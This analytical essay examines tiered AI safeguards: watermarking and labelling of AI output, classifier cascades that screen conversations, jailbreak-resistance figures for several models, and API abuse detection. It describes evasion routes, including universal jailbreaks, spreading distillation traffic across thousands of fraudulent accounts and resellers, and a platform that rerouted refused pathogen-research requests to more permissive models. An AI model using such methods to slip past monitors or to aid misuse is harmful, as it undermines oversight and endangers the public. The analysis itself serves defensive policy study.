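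In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code calls for both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. According to OpenAI, short passages rarely contain enough text for reliable detection.

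Both reasons are sound, but most product reviews, comments and scam messages are shorter than 150 words. An adversary who floods a site with short comments doesn't need an unmarked tool, because each comment, like each of Michael Smith's songs, is too small for the safeguard.

Article 50(4) comes closer to tiering by salience. It requires deployers, the people and companies that use an AI system, to label deepfakes visibly. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, they must also label AI-made text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with special rules for satire and for text an editor has reviewed. An AI-written love letter from a romance scammer falls outside that duty, which the scammer would ignore anyway. The letter may carry a watermark, but the victim has no access to the detector.

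### What a missing mark tells a reader

Most weak tiers harm people only through the abuse that gets through them. Marking has an additional cost, because a mark on some content changes how people read the rest. Let *p* be the share of all items that are AI-made, and *m* the share of AI-made items that carry a mark. If nobody marks genuine items as AI-made, the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is

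*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*)

If 500 of 1,000 items are AI-made and developers mark 90% of those, 50 AI-made items remain unmarked alongside the 500 genuine ones, so an unmarked item has a 9% chance (50/550) of being AI-made. If developers mark only 20% of the AI-made items, the chance is 44% (400/900).

If half the items in a stream are AI-made and 20% of those are marked, a reader who assumes that 90% are marked will think one unmarked item in 11 is AI-made, when the true figure is four in nine. Without any marks, the same reader might have correctly guessed that half the items were AI-made.

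Senator Becker, who wrote both the original Act and SB 1000, made a similar argument against visible labels. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Becker warned that such labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. This is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how people read labels. Dropping the visible label may not solve the problem, because California also wants large platforms to read the hidden marks and show users the result. Users will then see labels on some posts and not on others.

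The calculation also treats all AI-made items alike, although people who want to deceive are the least likely to use a tool that marks its output. Suppose that 20 of the 500 AI-made items are deliberate deceptions made with tools that mark nothing, and that developers mark 90% of the other 480. The unmarked items are then 500 genuine ones, 48 harmless AI-made ones and 20 deceptions.

Only 12% of unmarked items are now AI-made, which gives a reader some reason to trust them. But 20 of the 568 unmarked items, or 3.5%, are deceptions, compared with 2% of the whole stream. The share is higher because marking removed harmless items from the unmarked group and left every deception in it.

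### How often platforms show the marks

On real platforms, the share of AI-made content that is marked is closer to 20% than to 90%. In 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

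For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit from March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The last column below applies the formula to the results, on the invented assumption that half of each platform's content is AI-made:

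| Platform | Test items labelled | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
| YouTube | about 50% | about 33% |
| TikTok | about 33% | about 40% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 46% |

On Instagram, users could infer almost nothing from a missing label. The true labelling rates are probably lower than those measured, because the test used only three large companies' tools and real users also post content from tools that add no marks. The samples are too small to rank platforms with similar results.

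Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Platforms were responsible for other failures. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

Labelling can work when AI tools mark their output and platforms read the marks. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item a reporter had made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. In May 2026, YouTube also said it would label videos with significant AI use even if the uploader doesn't disclose it, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Such labels don't depend entirely on a mark, so they could reach content from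 unmarked tools, though YouTube will presumably make more mistakes on that content.

Viewers who want to check content themselves have little more success. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an August 2026 survey with the human rights organisation WITNESS, covered 13 companies large enough to fall under California's original threshold. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator. The test took place within weeks of the legal deadline, so the figures may already have improved.

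### The tools behind abusive and deceptive imagery

The audits cover people who use well-known tools and do nothing to hide it. Many makers of sexual deepfakes use other tools. According to the California committee's analysis, people first used the technology mostly against celebrities, until open-source models made it cheap and easy to use. Websites and phone apps then appeared that turn an ordinary photograph of a person, sometimes a child, into a realistic nude image. People visited these "nudification" sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024, which suggests heavy use, though not every visit produces an image.

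The timing suggests that users of nudification sites weren't trying to avoid marks. OpenAI began adding signed metadata to its images in 2024 and watermarks in May 2026, and the legal duties came later still. The sites were already busy before most of this happened. Their users already preferred these unmarked tools, probably because the tools would undress someone in a photograph, which large providers generally refuse to do.

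A mark would also have done little for the victims. In February 2024, deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. Classmates may well know that such a picture is fake, but it still humiliates the girl. A safeguard against making the image addresses that harm more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). These maximum fines are more than twice those for failing to mark AI-made content.

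The evidence on political fakes is thinner. The committee's examples include a recording that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to boast of rigging it, and a 2024 video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. The analysis doesn't identify the tool used for either. Both relied on forged speech, and OpenAI began watermarking speech generated in ChatGPT and its API only in July 2026, so the makers could have used many tools without thinking about marks. Indicator also mentions bad actors who use tools that won't mark their fakes, but they may not have switched from tools that would.

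OpenAI could test for displacement. Since October 2026 it has watermarked ChatGPT's text in the EU but not elsewhere, so it could compare how misuse of ChatGPT changes inside and outside the EU, and check whether misuse of unmarked text from the API rises among European customers. It might find very little displacement, because a spammer has hardly any reason to avoid a watermark that only a few approved institutions can read.

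### Marks for people with nothing to hide

Defenders of marking can accept all this and reply that marks are meant for honest users. Most people who generate a picture aren't trying to deceive anyone, but their pictures reach viewers who don't know where they came from. A label that stayed with the picture of the Pope in his puffer coat would have kept many viewers from being fooled. Elon Musk, who shared the Harris video, said two days later that it was satire. If so, a label would have done him no harm, and viewers would have learned the same thing at once.

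This is a good reply for marked content. A newspaper that finds OpenAI's watermark in a supposed photograph from a war zone learns something useful, even if most forgers use other tools. Marks also barely affect honest users. OpenAI found no measurable loss of quality from its text watermark, and hidden marks don't spoil a picture.

Marks on genuine content may help more against deception than marks on AI-made content. Camera makers and news organisations already use Content Credentials to certify where their pictures came from, and California's plan includes labelling a significant portion of real content as real. If a reader looks for a newspaper's valid signature, a forger gains nothing by switching to an unmarked tool, because he needs a false signature. C2PA's assurance levels matter in this case. But most genuine pictures will remain unsigned for years, so a reader can't treat an unsigned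 picture as fake.

The reply fails when people treat a missing mark as evidence that content isn't AI-made. OpenAI's checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no mark, and Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still be AI-made. Instagram users get no such warning when they see an unlabelled picture.

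## Monitoring of model outputs: protection by type of harm, model and access route

The companies that run AI models can check a conversation as it happens and block an answer before the user sees it, whereas provenance marks matter only after a model has produced something. How closely the companies check depends on the subject, the model and how the user accesses the model.

### How a provider screens a conversation

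Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers that scan the user's messages and the model's answers and can block either. Later, software and sometimes staff review flagged accounts, which the company may restrict or ban.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card (a developer's safety report on a model) that describes its classifiers. A fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that reasons about safety rules assesses what threat, if any, the answer poses and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it can continue.

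When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, the user usually still gets an answer. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the system passes the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. The margin frustrates honest users, but an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless requests and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

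### What a cascade catches

OpenAI's fast classifier and slower model form a cascade. Suppose that the first check flags 95% of harmful conversations, and that the second catches 98% of the harmful ones it receives. Together they catch

0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%

The total can't exceed the share caught by the first, low-compute check, because the second check isn't run on conversations that the first one misses. Making the second check perfect would therefore raise the total only to 95%. Raising the first check from 95% to 99% would bring it to 97%.

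Operators accept that ceiling because a cascade saves so much. Take a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and suppose that the first check also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The second check costs 100 times as much per conversation and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless conversations it reads. With these invented figures, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Cascade | Costly check on everything |
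|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 93 | 98 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 500 | 10,000 |
| Relative cost | 6 | 100 |

Catching the last five harmful conversations would cost almost 17 times as much and block 9,500 more harmless ones.

One way to raise the maximum share of harmful conversations a cascade can catch is to run several lightweight checks first and pass on anything that any of them flags, as OpenAI does. If two classifiers each catch 95% and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99.75%, and the whole cascade catches 97.8%. But similar classifiers tend to miss similar conversations, so the real gain is probably smaller. The later check would also have to process almost twice as many conversations.

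All these rates describe a fixed set of harmful conversations. A 95% catch rate gives much less protection than it seems to against an adversary who can keep trying and then reuse whatever gets through.

A cascade still differs from tiering by salience. Every conversation gets the same first check, and its content determines whether it gets the second. A private chat is treated the same way as one that might end up in a newspaper.

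However, OpenAI's cascade covers only two areas of harm. The first check is not designed to pass on other conversations, such as one in which someone asks for help defrauding pensioners, so trained refusal or some other safeguard has to stop those requests. The cascade is part of a strong tier of safeguards that OpenAI has defined by type of harm.

### Strong protection for biology, less for other harms

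A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so it compares systems by how long an expert needs to find one.

That month it published a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, an expert tried to get answers to biological misuse requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse. This took 10 minutes on the first system, where a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours on the second, where the expert had to develop a new attack.

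This roughly fortyfold increase is encouraging, but it comes from two systems and one team of testers. Part of the increase depends on whether somebody had already published a working attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its expert, although a novice can copy a published attack until the developer fixes the weakness. The comparison also measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

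Other subjects had much weaker protection. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI carries out these tests, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Because both figures come from the same model, differences between companies can't explain the gap. Davies attributes it to the effort companies put into protecting a narrow set of subjects.

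Cyber safeguards have since begun to catch up. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem.

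Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI tests its own models with a set of jailbreak attempts for each type of harm. The table shows the percentage of attempts that each model resisted. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the previous generation, GPT-6 Sol is a lower-cost alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the new models.

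| Type of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worst in biology, even though companies guard that subject most closely. These tests probably measure trained refusal without the classifiers, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites the cybersecurity figures as evidence of better training. If so, the older model relied on its classifiers to stop biological misuse. The attempts may also be harder to resist for some types of harm than others, so comparing models within a row is safer than comparing rows.

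For everyday harms, a low failure rate can still produce a lot of abuse. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might break its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. That is 560 in every million, few of which would make news.

### Differences between models and access routes

Some leading models are also much better protected than others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four of them and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and probably more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every attack.

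GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only about one in ten severe biological attacks in OpenAI's own test. FAR.AI's test used different attacks, but a likely explanation for the difference in results is that FAR.AI faced the classifiers as well as the model. Without the classifiers, the model might have been easy to break.

More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In a public competition to attack AI systems, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort developers put into it and which systems they give their best safeguards.

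A company's cheaper models can therefore form a weak tier. Of the severe biological attacks, 27% succeeded against GPT-6 Luna, compared with 1.8% against Astra. This weakness matters because Luna scored 49.1% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, well above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. OpenAI puts further safeguards around Luna too, so these figures overstate what an attacker could get from it in practice.

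A single model can have strong and weak tiers of safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations some help it denies to everyone else, while still monitoring them and blocking the most dangerous requests. Accounts it considers higher risk face stricter limits than ordinary users. As with trusted traveller programmes at airports, the protection these tiers provide depends on whether adversaries can get into the trusted group.

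Monitoring also depends on the technical route. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself, as well as for misuse by people. Monitoring for unauthorised actions doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces OpenAI offers developers. Some requests through another interface carry no lasting identifier, so OpenAI can send an alert about one of them but can't connect it to the next or automatically pause the conversation. The misuse monitor covers all conversations, but any safeguard that looks for a pattern over time is weaker when requests can't be linked.

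Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and turn off any classifiers, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. But some of the less well-defended models that companies run themselves took AISI's experts about as little time to break as open-weight models did.

### Which tiers can replace one another

Adversaries usually can't substitute one type of harm for another, so strict protection for biology shouldn't increase fraud.

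The exception is an adversary whose goal is broader than the category. An extortionist who can't get help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, may decide to run scams instead. Anthropic says that fraud and scams without a cyber element fall outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of the activities it lists as out of scope. Likewise, a person who wants to kill many people may not care whether the weapon is biological or chemical. A company could check for this kind of switching by comparing the same accounts' fraud requests before and after it tightened its cybersecurity classifiers.

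Different models are much closer substitutes, because several may be able to answer the same question. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. For this task, Fable 5's safeguards did very little to stop an adversary who was willing to use another model.

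The response to this discovery seems to have depended more on salience than on severity. Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. But the US government heard about it and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.

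Anthropic now proposes to rate jailbreaks partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects it.

An adversary choosing between models weighs the value of each one's help against the cost of getting it. Suppose the best model's help is worth $20,000 to him and finding a jailbreak costs $14,000, so he gains $6,000. A weaker model's help is worth only $8,000, but jailbreaking it costs $58, so he gains $7,942. He therefore chooses the weaker model. If only the best model can do the job, he has to spend the $14,000 or give up.

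The values in this example are invented, and FAR.AI's costs indicate how hard an attack is to find with its tools, not what anyone would pay for one. FAR.AI also argues that attackers refused by one model will try others. This is plausible, but its experiment tested models, not attackers' behaviour, so it shows that weak tiers exist but not that anyone moved to them.

Companies could look for such moves within their own products. If a classifier blocks a request to Astra and the same account then sends it to Luna, OpenAI has a record of both requests. It would learn much less if the user took the request to another company.

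Anthropic's system automatically sends blocked requests to a weaker model. Meta's advertising system similarly rerouted scam advertisements away from Taiwan, but Anthropic reroutes requests on purpose, assuming that the weaker model can't give as much dangerous help. Anthropic has to keep checking that assumption as the fallback models improve.

### Requests that fit no single category

Tiers by type of harm work only if the provider can tell which type of harm a request involves. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

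- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, are part of security professionals' daily work but could do great harm. The classifiers aim to block these too, until Anthropic can better restrict them to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, mostly help defenders. The classifiers still block a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
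- **Benign uses**, such as fixing known flaws, should get through.

The difference between a legitimate break-in and a criminal one is whether the system's owner agreed to it. A classifier often can't determine this from the conversation, and a criminal can lie about it.

Requests that could fit two categories are harder still. Anthropic prohibits help with phishing (deceptive messages) when the purpose is to deliver malicious software. Deceptive messages without such software count as fraud, which its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover. But the message may be worded the same way in both cases, and the conversation may not show what the sender plans to attach.

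Separate classifiers can also miss a request that partly concerns each of their subjects. Suppose two classifiers each estimate the chance that a request belongs to their category and pass it on if the estimate is at least 50%. If both give a mixed request 40%, neither passes it on, yet the chance that it belongs to at least one category is 1 − 0.60² = 64% if the two estimates are independent. A provider could fix this particular problem by combining the scores.

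It could also replace the narrow first check with one for any kind of serious harm. But the first check in a cascade needs little compute partly because its task is simple, and a broader check would probably need more compute or make more mistakes.

Some harm becomes clear only across several conversations, so OpenAI has expanded how much context its monitors can use for high-risk users. This helps with users it already suspects, but an adversary who has not yet aroused suspicion gets less scrutiny.

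### False alarms and computing costs

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a weaker model. It said that Fable 5 might otherwise help a malicious user towards a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, it introduced a classifier that reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had therefore been blocking mostly requests that it later considered safe to answer. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use it for much of their work.

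A test by the model evaluator Vals AI indicates how many harmless questions the classifiers blocked. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when a weaker model answered the ones the classifiers blocked. Counting those as failures reduced the score to 55.56%, so the classifiers had blocked at least 37% of the questions. Since these were exam questions, nearly all of the blocks were presumably false alarms. The same scoring change lowered Fable 5's overall score across Vals AI's tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so most users would hardly have noticed the strict screening that heavily burdened scientists.

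OpenAI has become stricter about biology as well. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the safeguarded versions of two of its models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99.0% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, but the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio counted any response that didn't substantively answer the question as a refusal, so some of these refusals weren't outright blocks.

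Companies publish less about the resources screening requires. OpenAI mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra's own behavior whenever customers let it use tools. It also reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 processor-hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. That estimate excludes the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks.

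### The case for uneven protection

AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to protect, because strict safeguards disrupt fewer legitimate users. This is a good argument for blocking detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, which few people need, but a much weaker one for restricting biology as a whole. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the field where AI could do the most good, and points out that dangerous work can have good purposes. For example, scientists grow pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom.

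Severity is a stronger justification. SecureBio's results allow an estimate of how severe a harm must be before stricter screening is worthwhile. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 harmless biology requests for every harmful one. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol's rates to Astra's would block 370 more harmless requests for each harmful request received, and raise the chance of refusing the harmful one by 16.7 percentage points. That is about 2,200 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request refused.

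If each false alarm causes an honest user $1 worth of trouble, the stricter setting is worthwhile when answering a harmful request would cause more than about $2,200 of damage on average. The average damage from helping people try to start a pandemic could easily exceed that, even if very few of the people asking would succeed, while the damage from an insulting message almost certainly wouldn't. The ratio of harmless to harmful requests is invented, and SecureBio's harmless requests may be more likely to cause false alarms than ordinary ones. But the calculation shows why a provider can reasonably accept many more false alarms in biology than in harassment.

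Another argument for strong safeguards on the leading models is that they give governments and companies time to prepare. AISI points out that the cost of developing a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly. Once many developers can afford one, it becomes very difficult to ensure that all of them protect it. Safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the point at which malicious users get cheap access to a dangerous ability. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, for instance, defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

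The buffer may be short. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These figures cover only cybersecurity, and the gap in biology could differ.

A poorly protected commercial model can end the buffer even sooner. If two companies' models can give the same dangerous help and one costs less than $300 to jailbreak, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an open-weight version. Strengthening safeguards on the easily jailbroken model could then gain months, while strengthening them further on the better-protected model would gain little time. FAR.AI reports that other leading developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

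## API abuse detection: accounts, resellers and models outside the provider's control

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss abuse that only shows up across thousands of them. AI companies therefore also look at who opened each account, who pays for it, what it sends and which other accounts seem to be linked to it.

### What a provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace some of this activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The prompts alone might not have exposed the accounts, since a typical one asked for careful data analysis. It looked suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

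How much a provider knows about a customer depends on the route the customer takes:

| Access route | What the provider usually knows | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free account or subscription | An email address or phone number, and a card if the user pays | A banned user opens another under a new name |
| Standard API account | A payment card, the traffic and usually the content | Fraudsters open thousands with false identities |
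| Programmes for education, start-ups and security research | Some proof that the customer qualifies | Applicants can fake the proof |
| Large business account | A company and a contract, but sometimes no stored content | Thieves steal the company's API keys |
| Another company's cloud service | The traffic, while the cloud company handles sign-up and billing | Neither company sees the whole picture |
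| Vetted access to restricted models | The organisation and its purpose | Someone breaks into a trusted organisation |

An API key is the password that a customer's software sends with each request. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still block an answer as it is generated, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards.

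An access route with its own entry requirements isn't necessarily safer. In February 2026, Anthropic said that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups to set up accounts, and that it had strengthened verification for those programmes. It can require other customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, so an account that raises no suspicion presumably never faces that check.

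### Staying below the threshold

Suppose a provider investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day. Someone who wants to send three million a day can avoid investigation by using 3,000 accounts. Phone numbers for those accounts would cost $900 at 30 cents each, plus the cost of payment cards. Lowering the threshold to 100 would raise the number of accounts needed to 30,000 and the cost of phone numbers to $9,000, but it would also flag many honest programmers whose coding software sends hundreds of requests a day.

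Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives enough figures to work out how thinly four Chinese AI developers spread their requests to its Claude models:

| Developer | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | One day, at the peak | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
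| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

These are averages, and some accounts were surely busier than others, but no sensible per-account limit would catch an account that sends six requests a day. As with Michael Smith's songs, the abuse is large only in total, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

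Resellers make API abuse harder to detect. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Conversely, a single account that Anthropic investigated was serving more than a dozen unrelated people.

### Copying a model's abilities

The four developers in the table used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic objects when competitors covertly distill Claude, which it doesn't offer in China.

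In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

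Anthropic competes with these companies and cites their copying as a reason for export controls on advanced chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Google said the companies and researchers attempting such copying came from around the world.

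Most of this evidence shows what access adversaries used, but not that they moved to it from another tier. The Chinese developers had no legitimate tier to leave, and they would have wanted Claude's answers regardless of the checks other customers faced. Three episodes reveal more about how they chose.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. The ban clearly caused the shift, but the new accounts were the same kind as the old ones.

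Zhipu wanted to copy American models' cybersecurity abilities and started with Claude Fable 5, which has strict safeguards in that area. The safeguards made the copying work badly, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to another American company's leading model and to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says they switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, with a named adversary and a motive, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned the motive or how much Zhipu lost by switching.

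MiniMax, by contrast, chose its target by the model's value to an attacker. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An adversary who weighs a model's capabilities against the difficulty of accessing it might behave like Zhipu one month and like MiniMax the next.

### A fall of 90% or more

One developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude rejected the vast majority, but nobody was arrested for the attempts, and the developer then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. The Carnival Booth method likewise uses trial runs to find what gets through.

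In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that attackers harvested around 90 to 99% less data because of new methods. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to the amount of reasoning extracted.

Anthropic also began charging for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. This raises *c*, the cost per attempt in the deterrence threshold formula, and makes 12,000 trial runs less attractive. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began copying. It says it gave up meaningful revenue, since copiers are paying customers.

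Copiers can still learn from answers without the full reasoning. In Anthropic's experiment, a model trained on Claude's complete reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. No score is given for the same model without training on Claude's output, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit the summaries preserve.

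One of the new safeguards also creates a tier, because it exempts older accounts. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't alter the earlier part of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, which was a common way to extract reasoning. The exemption spares existing customers from rewriting their software at once, but it presumably makes their accounts more valuable to copiers.

The 90% fall describes only the tier that Anthropic strengthened. Copiers may have given up, found a method that Anthropic doesn't detect, or gone to another company. Anthropic warns that they can turn to less protected models. Measuring how many did so would take figures from the other companies for the same months, and they haven't published any.

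### Researchers who avoided the strictest safeguards

Anthropic's biology cases come closer to showing what people do after a refusal. The company withholds the researchers' names and countries and doesn't claim they intended harm.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked being blocked, and had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

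Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The developer also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and wrote a test that failed if the platform sent Claude a request that Claude would normally reject.

The classifier therefore protected Claude but sent the requests to other models. How much those models helped is unknown, but Anthropic infers from later documents that the research continued.

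Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher sent thousands of messages, all to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards forced the researcher to use them. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report any failed attempts on stronger models, and the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for their price or out of habit.

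Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, because neither model can do expert biology. A lightly guarded tier allows less harm when its model can't do much.

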